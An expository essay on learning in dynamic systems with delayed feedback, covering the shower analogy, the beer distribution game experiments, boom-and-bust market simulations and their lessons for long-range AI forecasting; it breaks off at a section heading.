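# How people learn in dynamic systems with delayed feedback, and what this implies for forecasting AI

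## Why systems with delays are hard to learn from

Dynamic decision making is a field of psychology and management science that studies how people make a series of choices in a situation that keeps changing, partly by itself and partly because of their earlier choices. Examples include running a warehouse, fighting a forest fire, and keeping a diabetic's blood sugar steady. Researchers put people in charge of simulations of these tasks and observe what they learn from results that come late, vary by chance, or depend on their own actions. Anyone who tries to judge the course of artificial intelligence (AI) over decades faces similar results, so it is worth asking what they can learn from these experiments.

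### A shower with a long pipe

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the goods in a warehouse or the people in a shop. A flow is a rate at which a stock fills or drains, so it always has a unit of time in it: crates per week, customers per hour. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper from the management school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writes the relation as a sum over time:

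$$S_t = S_0 + \int_0^t (A - L)\,dt$$

Here $S$ is the stock, $A$ is the rate at which units arrive, and $L$ is the rate at which they leave. The stock rises as long as $A$ is larger than $L$, even if $A$ is shrinking.

A manager can seldom set $S$ directly. The manager places orders, and the goods come later. A delay is the time between an action and its effect, or between the effect and somebody noticing it. The supply line is everything that someone has ordered or set in motion and that has not yet arrived. It is a stock as well, which orders $O$ fill and arrivals drain:

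$$SL_t = SL_0 + \int_0^t (O - A)\,dt$$

In Sterman's example, a retailer that wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver must keep 6,000 widgets on order. If delivery slows to twelve weeks, the retailer must keep 12,000 on order, even though sales have not changed.

If your shower is cold and you turn up the hot tap, nothing happens at first, because the hot water takes time to travel through the pipes, as Budd explains in *The shower equation* (2021). Sterman counts the morning shower among his stock-management tasks, and the terms fit it well enough. The stock is the bather's warmth, with heat flowing in from the water and out into the air. Turning the tap is like placing an order, and the supply line is the hot water that has left the tap but that the bather can't feel yet because it hasn't reached the shower head.

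*To Shower or Not to Shower* (Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues, 1994) describes a small simulation of a bather who wants water at 25 degrees Celsius. Cold water at 10 degrees runs at a fixed 15 litres a minute, the tap can add up to 30 litres a minute of hot water at 70 degrees, and the mixture takes four seconds to travel through the pipe. For each degree the water is too hot or too cold, the bather aims to turn the tap by a tenth of the range left in the direction needed, and takes six seconds to make the turn.

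This seemingly sensible behaviour quickly leads the bather to overshoot. Suppose the water starts at 22.5 degrees and any change at the tap takes exactly four seconds to reach the bather (a simplification, since the delay in the simulation is smoother). The tap passes the correct setting, one sixth of the way round the scale, after about one second, but the bather doesn't feel comfortable water until about second five. By then the tap is more than a quarter of the way round, and the pipe holds increasingly hot water, up to about 31 degrees, which will reach the bather however they turn the tap next.

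How much the supply line matters depends on the task, which Sterman illustrates by applying one routine to two jobs. A person hammering in a nail can check whether it sticks out, hit it if it does, and check again. This works because each blow takes effect at once, so there is no supply line. A diner using the same routine would check whether they were hungry, order a meal if they were, and check again. Because hunger lasts until the first plate arrives, they would order another dinner every time the waiter passed. Nobody does this in a restaurant, but plenty of people have overcooked a meal on an electric range because they forgot the heat still in the coils after they switched it off. Sterman treats whether people attend to the supply line in a particular situation as an empirical question, and he investigated it with the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain.

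### Two things called feedback

In everyday speech, feedback usually means outcome feedback, which is information about how something turned out, such as an exam mark, a sales figure or the feel of the water on your back. Engineers use the word to mean that an action changes its surroundings, which then shape the next action. This is called action feedback, and Sterman recalls that the psychologist Robin Hogarth complained in 1981 that researchers on judgment had paid too little attention to it.

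Sterman gives the example of a firm that raises production. The extra output changes the price of its goods and the demand for them. It may also make labour and materials scarcer, and competitors may react. These effects change how much the firm should produce next time. The firm gets this action feedback whether or not anyone reports it, but it gets outcome feedback only if someone reports the profit to the people who made the decision.

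Some loops of action feedback push a system back towards a target, as when a bather feels cold and turns up the heat. Engineers call these negative or balancing loops. In a positive or reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction, as when customers recommend a product and the people they bring in recommend it too. People learn from outcome feedback, but much of what they need to learn is how the action feedback works, and they may learn very little about that from an outcome alone.

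### Learning as a loop

*Learning in and about complex systems* (Sterman, 1994) describes learning as a feedback process. A person makes a decision that changes the world, receives information about the result, interprets it, and decides again. The interpretation depends on the person's mental model, meaning their beliefs about what causes what and how quickly effects follow.

Sterman borrows the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning from the organisation theorist Chris Argyris. In single-loop learning, a person corrects their decisions but keeps the same mental model. In double-loop learning, the results also change the mental model, and with it the rule for deciding. A bather who thinks the tap acts at once keeps switching between hot and cold, and could keep doing so indefinitely. Once the bather realises that water takes time to travel through the pipe, they can turn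 the tap slightly and wait. Double-loop learning is far more useful, and the bather can apply it to other showers.

Delay makes it harder to tell which decision caused which result. During the four seconds in which nothing happens, the bather keeps turning the tap. When the water finally runs hot, the bather naturally blames the latest turn, which had nothing to do with it. Delay also limits how often people can act, see the result and adjust, a point that Sterman stresses. A person who sees results the next day can do this a few hundred times a year. Someone whose results take ten years to arrive can do it perhaps four times in a career, and by the time a result arrives, the world may have changed so much that the lesson no longer applies.

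How hard a delay is to learn from depends on more than its length. A bather who knows that the pipe takes four seconds can wait four seconds, and Morecroft and colleagues note that most people eventually find a stable setting. A delay is much harder to allow for when nobody knows about it. The same is true when its length depends on the manager's own actions, a possibility that Sterman includes in his general description of these tasks. If a supplier takes longer to deliver whenever orders pile up, a retailer who responds to slow deliveries by ordering more makes them slower.

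Noise is variation in results that the decision being judged did not cause. For example, if somebody fills a kettle in the kitchen and the shower goes cold just after the bather has touched the tap, the bather may well conclude that they turned it the wrong way. Repeated trials average out the noise, but it can take many of them. Suppose one way of setting the tap beats another by one degree on average, while chance typically shifts the comparison on any single morning by five degrees. Over $n$ mornings, the chance part of the average shrinks to about $5/\sqrt{n}$ degrees. After 25 mornings it is still one degree, as large as the advantage. After 100 mornings, or a little over three months, it is half a degree, and the better method begins to be distinguishable. If each trial took ten years, the same comparison would take a thousand years, unless many trials could run side by side.

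Repetition does not fix confounded feedback, in which results come partly from the learner's own actions and so do not show whether the judgment behind those actions was right. For example, a lodger believes that the hot water in her boarding house always runs out, so she turns the tap to full to be warm while it lasts. Five minutes later the tank is empty. This happens every morning, and each time it seems to confirm her belief. The tank might have lasted fifteen minutes at a moderate setting, but she never showers that way. To find out, she would have to act against her belief at least once, which the belief itself makes seem foolish.

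Other people's actions can make the result even harder to interpret. Morecroft and colleagues later connected two showers to a single supply of hot water. Each shower's share of the supply is its own tap setting divided by the sum of both settings. When one bather turns up the heat, the other's water cools. The second bather then turns up the heat, and the first one's water cools again. Neither knows that the other is there, and each feels only a temperature that both have affected.

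Sharing hot water does no harm in the special case where the bathers and their showers are identical. Both people then adjust in step and split the hot water evenly, so each shower behaves as if it stood alone. Without that symmetry, Morecroft and colleagues think, both people could fail to find a comfortable setting however long they stay in. This is a claim about a model, and they concede that domestic plumbing rarely links two showers so strongly. They mean the showers as a metaphor for departments that compete for cash or firms that compete for market share, where a strong link is more plausible.

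### Where the research came from

The study of such systems grew out of control engineering. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, adapted from a 1989 talk, Jay Forrester recalls working at MIT during the Second World War on control mechanisms for radar antennae and gun mounts, and later building digital computers. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school. There, people from General Electric told him they were puzzled that their household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts, then had to lay off half the staff a few years later.

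Forrester was not entirely convinced by the obvious explanation for the swings in employment at General Electric, the business cycle. He found out how the company made its decisions on hiring and inventory, then worked those rules forward week by week in a notebook with columns for inventories, employees and orders. He found that the rules alone could make employment swing widely, even if incoming orders stayed constant. On this view, the business cycle was an open-loop explanation, one that blames outside events for behaviour that the system and the people in it generate themselves. But because the simulation held orders constant, it could not show how much of the actual swing came from the company's rules and how much from its customers.

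A 27-page memo followed in 1956, then an article in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958 and the book *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. Lane traces this sequence in *Fons et origo* (2022). The field was first called industrial dynamics, a name that appeared in the title of the 1958 article, and became known as system dynamics later in the 1960s.

Forrester simulated the rules that companies followed, while psychologists wanted to see what people would do. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Ward Edwards described how dynamic decisions differ from an ordinary choice between two gambles. They come in a sequence, earlier decisions affect later ones, and the environment may change either by itself or because of what the person has done. Berndt Brehmer, a psychologist at Uppsala in Sweden, added timing to this description. In many real tasks, the situation keeps changing while the person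 decides, so the right decision is no use if it is made at the wrong moment.

Such tasks were nearly impossible to study with pencil and paper, because a questionnaire doesn't change in response to the answers. Once psychologists had computers, they could build microworlds, simplified simulations that a person tries to control. In one of Brehmer's, the player is a fire chief who reads reports from a spotter plane and sends out units while the fire keeps spreading. The units take time to arrive, so the chief has to send enough for the size the fire will be when they get there.

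Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues in Germany used a complex simulation instead. In *Lohhausen*, the player is mayor of a small German town for ten simulated years, with dictatorial powers and more than 100,000 possible courses of action. The experimenter tells the player only to look after the townspeople's welfare, and the player must decide what that means. The experimenter provides information only when the player asks for it.

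Unlike a real mayor, a player in a microworld sees ten years of consequences within hours, and then another ten if the experimenter allows it. This compression makes it possible to observe learning, but it also usually removes the worst feature of a slow system, which is the wait.

### The forecaster's position

Forecasters can affect the systems they forecast, because people read forecasts and act on them. Forrester asserted in *Industrial Dynamics* that forecasting tends to ignore these effects. According to Lane, an early reviewer, A. Battersby, objected in 1963 by citing a published example that did consider them, and Lane thinks Battersby had the stronger argument. So forecasters have known about the problem for a long time, but knowing about it doesn't make the results any easier to interpret.

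Someone who forecasts in 2026 how AI will have changed the world by 2060 must wait 34 years for the outcome, and may not live to see it. There will be only one outcome, so the forecaster can't average over many to reduce the effect of luck. In the meantime, governments, companies and investors will act on forecasts, perhaps including this one. A warning of catastrophe may prompt precautions that prevent it, so the absence of a catastrophe by 2060 would not show that the warning was mistaken. Similarly, a prediction of fast progress may attract the money that makes progress fast. It is unclear how much a forecaster can learn from experience under these conditions, or how much we can infer about such learning from experiments that last an afternoon.

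## The beer distribution game

The beer distribution game takes about ninety minutes to play and simulates about eight months of trading in a supply chain. It grew out of Forrester's notebook simulation of General Electric, and thousands of people have played it, from high-school students to chief executives. MIT News reports that every new class at MIT's management school plays it at the start of the academic year. The best-known results come from an experiment that Sterman described in a 1987 working paper and published in *Management Science* in 1989. Most of his players gave far too little weight to what they had already ordered, and most later blamed their losses on customers, who had done almost nothing to cause them.

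### Four players and a deck of cards

Four people sit along a board that represents the route from brewery to shop. They play the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor and the factory, and pennies stand for cases of beer. Each week the retailer turns over a card showing how many cases the customers want, ships them if there are enough in stock, and sends an order slip to the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor in the same way, and the distributor from the factory, which decides how much to brew.

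Order slips and beer both take time to move along the board, so beer arrives at least four weeks after a player orders it. If the supplier has run out, the beer takes longer, and the player can't tell how much longer. The exception is the factory player, whose delay is fixed at three weeks because the factory has no supplier and no limit on its capacity.

Each case in stock costs its owner $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes a customer but cannot ship costs $1 a week until it goes out. Each player puts a dollar in a pot before the game, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the pot. Teammates may not discuss their orders, although they sit next to one another and can see the piles of pennies. Retailers discard the customers' cards face down, so nobody else learns what the customers ordered.

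Everyone starts with 12 cases in stock, and four cases a week flow through every stage of the chain. Customers buy four cases a week while the players learn the mechanics, then eight a week from week 5 until the end. Sterman told players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock to save money in the final weeks.

### Ten times the benchmark

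Sterman collected records of 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players kept their own accounts by hand, and he discarded every game with badly inconsistent records. That left 11 games and 44 players, who included MIT students at every level and senior executives of a large computer firm.

The system is too complex for anyone to calculate the perfect strategy, so Sterman simulated the game with many different settings of a simple ordering rule and used the cheapest as his benchmark. A team that followed it would have paid $204. The real teams paid $2,028 on average, about ten times as much. Some of that gap comes from hindsight, since Sterman chose the settings by testing them on the same customer demand that the players faced without knowing it in advance. But a more sophisticated strategy than this type of rule might cost less than $204.

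| Position | Highest weekly order (cases) | Variance of orders | Average cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | $380 | $54 |

All the games went wrong in much the same way. The retailer's stock fell first, then the shortage moved up the chain, and players responded by ordering more. Backlogs were worst between weeks 20 and 25, when they averaged about 35 cases. Then the beer arrived all at once, stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases, and orders collapsed. One full cycle took about 21 weeks. Although customers had raised their demand only once, by four cases a week, by week 20 the factory player was ordering 28 cases a week more than at the start. Researchers call this growth in the variability of orders along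 a supply chain the bullwhip effect.

These figures from the 1987 working paper match those that later researchers quote from the published article. Turner, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students*, give the same cost for each position as the working paper does. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, divided each variance in the article's table by that of the position below and got ratios of 1.77, 1.96 and 1.60. The variances above give the same ratios.

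Discarding 37 of 48 games could easily distort the results. Sterman found that the games with the largest swings also tended to have the most bookkeeping errors, so the 11 he kept probably make the players look slightly better than they were. Turner and colleagues avoided some of this problem by using a computer model to recalculate costs from the orders that 64 teams had recorded in classes in Texas and South Dakota. They dropped only the 20 teams whose own accounts disagreed most with the model. The remaining 44 teams had average costs of $4,802, more than 23 times Sterman's benchmark, and factory orders peaked at about 60 cases a week.

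Most of those players were ranch managers and other professionals who typically had at least 15 years' experience with crops and herds that take years to respond. This experience did not obviously help, as their teams' costs averaged $4,988, compared with $3,623 for teams made up mainly of undergraduates. The difference was not statistically significant, but with just six student teams, only a very large one would have been.

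### The ordering rule

Sterman's explanation for the swings starts from a rule for how a player might decide what to order:

$$O_t = \max\left(0,\; D_t + \alpha\,(S^* - S_t) + \alpha\beta\,(SL^* - SL_t)\right)$$

The player starts from $D_t$, the demand they expect, and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the stock they would like, $S^*$, and the stock they have, $S_t$. They then compare what is already on order, $SL_t$, with the amount they think ought to be on order, $SL^*$, and order less if too much is on its way. The formula takes a maximum because orders can't be negative.

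The supply line weight $\beta$ measures how much a case on order counts in a player's decision compared with a case in stock. A player with a weight of 1 treats the two alike, while a player with a weight of 0 ignores each order until the beer arrives.

Sterman estimated these numbers separately for each player from their orders, along with a fourth that controls how quickly expected demand follows recent orders. With only four adjustable numbers, the rule accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in a player's orders. On average, players tried to close 26% of the stock gap each week and had a supply line weight of 0.34, compared with 100% and 1 in the benchmark rule. Only five players had a supply line weight above two-thirds.

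Players also seem to have underestimated the delay. Even if customers had kept buying four cases a week, a player with a four-week delay would have needed 16 cases on order. The estimates suggest that players aimed for about eight, although that figure is rough because players differed so much.

The rule can fit a player's orders well even if the player never did this sum, and Sterman doesn't claim that players did. Someone who panicked at the sight of an empty warehouse would place similar orders. But the supply line weight helps explain the differences between players. In a team called Grizzly, the factory player tried to close 65% of the gap each week and had a weight of 0. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory player's orders rose from 4 to 50. The factory later had 69 cases in stock and hardly any orders to fill.

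The factory player in a team called Suds had a harder task because the distributor's orders reached 50. This player took full account of the supply line and closed about a third of the gap each week. The factory's orders began to fall before the backlog peaked, because enough beer was already on its way. They rose only 85% as much as the distributor's orders, so in this team the disturbance shrank at the last step.

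### One player, week by week

A simpler case shows what the supply line weight does. Suppose a player's supplier never runs out and always delivers after three weeks. The player has 12 cases in stock and wants to keep 12. Customers have been buying four cases a week, but in week 1 they start buying eight, and the player realises at once that the change is permanent. Each week the player takes a delivery, ships eight cases, checks the stock and then orders, correcting the whole gap. When the player orders, two earlier orders are still on the way, so at eight cases a week the supply line should hold 16.

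In week 1, 4 cases arrive and 8 leave, which reduces the stock to 8. The supply line holds 8, from two earlier orders of 4. A player with a weight of 1 orders 8 to cover demand, 4 to refill the stock and 8 to refill the supply line, or 20 in all. A player with a weight of 0 doesn't order the 8 for the supply line, and so orders 12. The table shows both players, with the amount on order counted just before the new order goes out.

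| Week | Weight 1: stock | On order | New order | Weight 0: stock | On order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 0 | 28 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 36 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
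| 10 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 13 | 12 | 16 | 8 | −4 | 32 | 24 |

The player with a weight of 1 places one large order, for 20 cases, in week 1. In weeks 2 and 3 the player orders only enough to cover demand, even though the stock is falling to zero, because the 20 cases already on order will fix the shortage. They arrive in week 4 and bring the stock back to 12, and nothing changes after that.

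With a weight of 0, the player sees the same empty shelves in week 3 and orders another 20 cases, although 28 are already on the way. By week 7 the stock has reached 32. The player stops ordering for four weeks, ignoring the supply line as it empties, and by week 13 owes customers four cases. If the table went on, the same pattern would repeat every 11 weeks indefinitely, with the stock rising to 40 each time, even though customers always buy eight cases a week.

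Ignoring the supply line does much less harm to a cautious player. If the player with a weight of 0 corrects only a quarter of the gap each week, the stock takes nine weeks to recover, peaks at just under 14 cases, and settles down. Sterman's players also corrected about a quarter of the gap on average, and they took some account of the supply line. They still did badly, partly because they were in a chain. If each player overreacts a little, the next player up sees a larger change in demand and overreacts to that. Suppliers also ran out of beer, which lengthened the delays just when everyone was ordering more. And the average hides players like the one at the Grizzly factory, who can upset a whole team.

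### Blaming the customers

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought the customers had ordered. Only the retailers had seen the cards, so everyone else had to guess. Most players drew a wave, with orders rising from four cases a week to a peak between 12 and 40, then falling to between 0 and 12. The factory and distributor players, who were furthest from the customers, tended to draw the largest waves. Few players drew a roughly flat line. When Sterman revealed the actual orders, many were shocked, and some didn't believe him.

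This is an open-loop explanation like the one that General Electric's managers had for their layoffs. A factory player can easily arrive at it, because the distributor's orders climb for weeks and then collapse. If the player assumes that the distributor is only passing on what customers want, it follows that the customers changed their minds. The player can't easily see that an empty factory warehouse makes the distributor wait longer, and that a distributor with a growing backlog may order even more. Part of the surge in orders therefore comes from the factory player's own earlier decisions.

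A better forecast of customer demand might have saved players some money, but it would not have stopped a player who ignored the supply line from ordering too much. Many players said they would have done better with better forecasts, but in the worked example both players have a perfect forecast from week 1, and one of them still swings between glut and shortage. Sterman's benchmark rule never revises its expected demand. It responds to the change in sales only through the corrections for stock and supply line, yet its costs were a tenth of the players'.

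A player who blames the customers will start another game determined to watch demand more closely, but will order the same way as before. That will probably produce another wave, which will look like more evidence that customers are fickle. This is single-loop learning with confounded feedback, and it gives the player no reason to examine the ordering rule that creates the wave.

Sterman offered this as a hypothesis about learning, and the debriefings don't test it. They record what people believed after a single game. He doesn't report how many sketches there were, and he didn't check whether players who blamed the customers improved less than those who blamed themselves. An experiment with twenty games in a row, discussed later, is better evidence on whether people improve. The sketches do show that a person can go through a whole cycle, lose money, and come away confident in a false explanation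 of what caused it.

### Causes of the bullwhip effect

The players may have been behaving more sensibly than this suggests. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman (2015) distinguishes operational explanations of the bullwhip effect, in which people respond rationally to their incentives and the information they have, from behavioural ones, in which people use rules of thumb poorly suited to the system. Suppose a brewery can meet only half of its orders and gives every shop half of what it asked for. A shop that wants 100 cases might then order 200. Sterman calls the extra 100 phantom orders. They make demand look much higher than it is, even though the shop is responding rationally to the shortage.

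Firms may also order in large batches to save on the fixed cost of each order, stock up while a supplier's prices are low, or revise their forecasts when sales change. These operational causes can make orders vary more than sales even when everyone understands the system.

The right remedy for hoarding depends on why people hoard. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, one driver in New Jersey joined a half-mile queue for petrol with his tank three-quarters full. If drivers like him are making a sensible calculation, a limit on purchases should shorten the queue. If they are frightened, Sterman argues, the limit may convince them that there is a shortage, and the queue may grow.

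The beer game leaves out most of the operational causes. The brewery has unlimited capacity, prices don't change, and a large order costs no less per case than a small one. But Croson and Donohue point out that in Sterman's version the players didn't know what demand would be. A retailer who sees demand double in week 5 can't know that it won't double again, so ordering extra could be reasonable.

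To remove this uncertainty, Croson and Donohue told 44 business students in Minnesota that customers would want between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on the board during the game. In theory, a player who knows this should order whatever their own customer has just ordered, so the variation in orders should not grow as it passes up the chain. In the experiment, it grew at 27 of the 33 links between players.

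All 44 students gave a case on order less weight than a case in stock, on average about an eighth as much. Croson and Donohue used a simpler formula than Sterman's, without his assumptions about how players form forecasts and choose a target stock, so the low weight is unlikely to be an artefact of how he set up his equation. They also ran an informal version with 20 members of an association of logistics managers. The variation grew at 75% of the links, even though many of these players already knew the game.

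In a second study, another 44 students could see everyone's current stock on the screen. This helped somewhat, especially the distributors and factories, who could see a shortage developing further down the chain. The variation now grew at 69% of the links, and 42 of the 44 players still underweighted the supply line.

### Unreliable partners

A player who knows exactly what customers will buy may still be unsure what the other players will order. If the retailer might suddenly order 50 cases, a wholesaler has good reason to hold extra beer. Croson, Donohue and colleagues, in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), call this uncertainty about other players coordination risk. They ran four experiments with 40 people each to test how much of the instability in orders it causes.

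The researchers first made the game very easy. Customers wanted four cases every week. The researchers announced this, displayed it on every screen, and quizzed players to make sure they understood. The game started with no stock and with the right number of cases already on the way, so a team whose members all ordered four cases every week would have paid nothing.

No team came close to ordering the best amount, four cases, every week. Even after the researchers removed two extreme teams from the analysis, factory players' largest weekly orders averaged 215 cases. About 72% of players ordered something other than four before anything unusual had happened to them, most of them in the first week. In a questionnaire after the game, several wrote that they knew four was the best order but didn't trust their teammates to stick to it. One factory player said they were "screwed" because incoming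 orders jumped from 6 to 200, fell back to 4, and then stopped after the player had tried to build up stock.

In the next experiment, the researchers publicly explained the cheapest ordering rule, including the need to count beer on order. The typical spread of a player's orders (the median standard deviation) fell from 15.7 cases to 5.4. The researchers then gave each player three computer partners that always followed the cheapest rule, and told the player so. The spread was 1.7 cases, compared with 3.9 for retailers in the first experiment, who are the fairest comparison because their incoming orders were also constant. In the last experiment, all the partners were human again and nobody explained the rule, but everyone started with 12 cases in stock. The spread was 3.8, and the median team cost was $1,890, compared with $9,151 in the first experiment.

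Unreliable partners largely explain the size of the swings, but not the neglect of the supply line. A little slack in the system, or some reason to trust the other players, removed most of the swings. The median weight players gave the supply line was 0.08 in the first experiment, 0.10 when they knew the best rule, 0.14 with computer partners and 0.24 with extra stock, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Players with computer partners had no one to distrust, and the researchers had explained the best rule to them in plain words. Nine of these 40 players ordered four cases every week, but most of the others still gave little weight to the beer already on its way.

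Underweighting the supply line makes a chain unstable, but something still has to disturb it. In Sterman's game, the disturbance was a single increase in customer demand. In the first experiment by Croson and colleagues, players disturbed the chain themselves by ordering a few extra cases to be safe. After that, it mattered how strongly people reacted to a shortage. The median player in the first experiment tried to close 47% of the stock gap each week, compared with 24% to 28% in the other three experiments. Croson and colleagues suggest that people feel less urgency when they have a reserve or reliable partners. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since none of the differences was clearly significant.

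Their simulations also suggest that the typical player's behavior doesn't fully explain the teams' results. When they put four identical players with the median settings from the first experiment in a chain, the factory's first peak was 16 cases and the total cost was $1,650. The real teams typically paid more than five times as much. Presumably one or two people with extreme reactions are enough to destabilize a team, which an average over players can't capture.

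*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an earlier experiment in which people played without partners. Each of 49 people managed the part of an economy that makes machinery and other capital goods. They had no time limit, and the screen showed every number in the system except future orders from the consumer goods industry. Those orders rose once, by about 11%, and then stayed the same. Penalty scores, which measure the average mismatch between capacity and demand, averaged 31 times the best possible score, or about 23 times without one disastrous run. Only four people brought the system back to balance before the end.

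This shows that such cycles can occur without distrust of human partners. It is weaker evidence about the supply line, because players took more account of it here. On average they corrected 55% of the gap in capacity and 40% of the gap in the supply line. The task also has a feedback loop that the beer game lacks. Making machinery requires machinery, so each order for more capacity adds to the demand the player is trying to meet. Many players kept chasing demand that their own orders had created.

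### Supply chains outside the classroom

Real supply chains show a similar pattern. Sterman reports in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that between 1950 and 2013, monthly growth in American production varied about one and a half times as much for materials as for consumer goods. Oil and gas drilling fluctuated about three times as much as oil and gas production. These figures fit both the beer game and the operational explanations, because real firms do face price changes, limited capacity and uncertain demand all at once.

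Real managers also have records, software and more than a minute or two to decide. Sterman doesn't find it credible that they forget what they have ordered. He thinks the problem arises across whole industries, where many firms are building at the same time and none knows what the others have under way. A property developer who knows all about their own half-finished office block may have little idea how many similar blocks will open in the same year. He notes that commercial construction, farm commodities and electronic components all combine long delays with poor knowledge of what competitors have started, and that all three are prone to booms and busts. The total supply line in such an industry is hard for anyone to see, and outsiders have the same difficulty judging what AI companies have in development.

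## A simulated market that booms and collapses

Sterman's beer game players played only once, so we can't tell much from their losses about what practice would have taught them. He and Mark Paich, an economist at Colorado College, later asked people to launch a new product five times in a simulated market. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, found that players earned more with practice but showed no sign of getting better at handling the feedback that made some markets hard. The article that followed in *Management Science* in 1993, under the same title, reaches the same conclusion.

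The simulated market follows a common pattern of boom and bust in business. Atari's sales of video games, for example, grew from $35 million in 1976 to more than $2 billion a few years later. Then the market filled up, and the company lost $539 million in 1983.

### Why sales peak and then fall

Suppose a million households might want a new product. Each quarter, advertising persuades 1% of the households without one to buy it. Each household that bought its first unit in the previous quarter recommends the product to two households, which buy it unless they already have one. Each quarter, 5% of owners also replace a worn-out unit. This model is simpler than Paich and Sterman's, but its sales also boom and then collapse. The table gives the results in thousands.

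| Quarter | Total sales | Of which replacements | Households still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 960 |
| 3 | 69 | 2 | 894 |
| 4 | 133 | 5 | 766 |
| 5 | 215 | 12 | 562 |
| 6 | 256 | 22 | 327 |
| 7 | 190 | 34 | 170 |
| 8 | 97 | 41 | 115 |
| 9 | 58 | 44 | 101 |
| 10 | 49 | 45 | 98 |

At first, few people who hear about the product already own it, so each group of buyers brings in a larger one, in a reinforcing loop. By the end of quarter 6, two-thirds of households own the product and most recommendations go to people who already have it. Sales then collapse, even though people like the product as much as before. The remaining demand is mostly for replacements and settles near 50,000 units a quarter, about a fifth of the peak.

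The size of the collapse depends on how long the product lasts and how strongly people recommend it. If the product lasts twice as long, replacement demand is 25,000 a quarter and sales fall to a tenth of their peak. If each buyer recommends it to one household instead of two, sales peak at only 54,000 a quarter.

If a company takes a year to build a factory and orders enough capacity in quarter 6 to meet that quarter's sales, it will be able to make 256,000 units in quarter 10, when customers want 49,000.

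### Running the company

Paich and Sterman's players each ran one company against a single simulated competitor that started on equal terms. Every quarter they set a price and a target for production capacity. A run lasted 40 quarters, and the software played the first two. Capacity moved towards the target with an average delay of four quarters, whether the player was expanding or cutting back.

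The company made its products to order. If orders exceeded capacity, a backlog built up, customers waited longer, and some went to the competitor. Each doubling of a company's total output cut its variable cost per unit by 20%, which gave players a reason to charge little and expand fast. But low prices attracted more customers, and every unit shipped added another person who could recommend the product, so players who pursued growth this way made the collapse earlier and worse.

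One player, whose profits over all his runs were slightly above average, kept a log of his first run. His market had strong word of mouth and few replacement purchases. Early on, he guessed that demand would peak at 300,000 units a quarter. As orders exceeded his capacity, he repeatedly raised his capacity target, eventually to five million. Three times, he vowed that the increase would be his last. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12, but his capacity kept growing until quarter 18, when it reached 3.7 million just as orders hit their lowest point. By quarter 21, he had lost $475 million and written "Fire the CEO" in his log. He recovered some of the money but finished with a loss of $268 million.

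Paich and Sterman compared the players with a benchmark rule that sets target capacity $C^*$ as follows:

$$C^*_t = 0.5\,D_{t-1}\,(1+g_{t-1})^{2.88}\left(\frac{B_t}{C_t}\right)^{0.83}$$

Here $D$ is total sales in the industry, $g$ is their latest growth rate, $B$ is the company's backlog and $C$ is its current capacity. Under this rule, the company aims for half the market, assumes growth will continue for almost three more quarters, and adds capacity if there is a backlog. For example, if industry sales were 200,000 and had just grown by 20%, the forecast would be about 338,000 and the company's half would be 169,000. A backlog one and a half times as large as capacity would raise the target to about 237,000. The price is always 25% above the cost of making a unit.

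This is a plain extrapolation that doesn't account for the market filling up or for what the competitor is doing. Paich and Sterman expected most players to beat it easily.

### Five launches each

The 122 players were students in a system dynamics course at MIT's management school. Most were studying for an MBA, and about a tenth were mid-career managers. They played at home over ten days, with no time limit on any decision. The screen showed 19 variables, and players could graph any of them back to the start of the run. They earned bonus marks for profit and had to keep a log of their strategy, which also counted towards their grade.

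The market had five versions. One was a base case, and the other four combined half or double the normal word of mouth with half or double the normal replacement rate. Each player played all five in one of five orders, so that each version came up about equally often as a first run, a second run and so on. Otherwise, later runs might have gone better only because their markets were easier. A few players didn't finish, which left 565 runs.

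Players earned an average of 13% of the benchmark profit in their first run and 63% in their fifth. These averages are about −12% and 54% in the statistical model, which weights each run's ratio to the benchmark equally. Players improved a lot by either measure, although their average profit did not rise between the fourth run and the fifth.

Even so, the benchmark rule earned more than the player in 492 of the 565 runs. Players beat it in fewer than 4% of first runs and 17% of fifth runs. Similarly, trend extrapolation later beat many people forecasting AI.

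Players did worst where the feedback was strongest. With strong word of mouth and few replacements, the average player lost $121 million, while the benchmark rule made $229 million. With weak word of mouth and frequent replacements, the average player made $605 million and the rule made $922 million.

Players captured a much smaller share of the available profit in the harder market, but in dollars they fell short by similar amounts in these two markets, $350 million and $317 million. Paich and Sterman had good reason to measure performance relative to the available profit, because a market with fewer sales offers less to win or lose. They found the same pattern when they divided profit by total sales instead.

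### Learning the numbers and learning the structure

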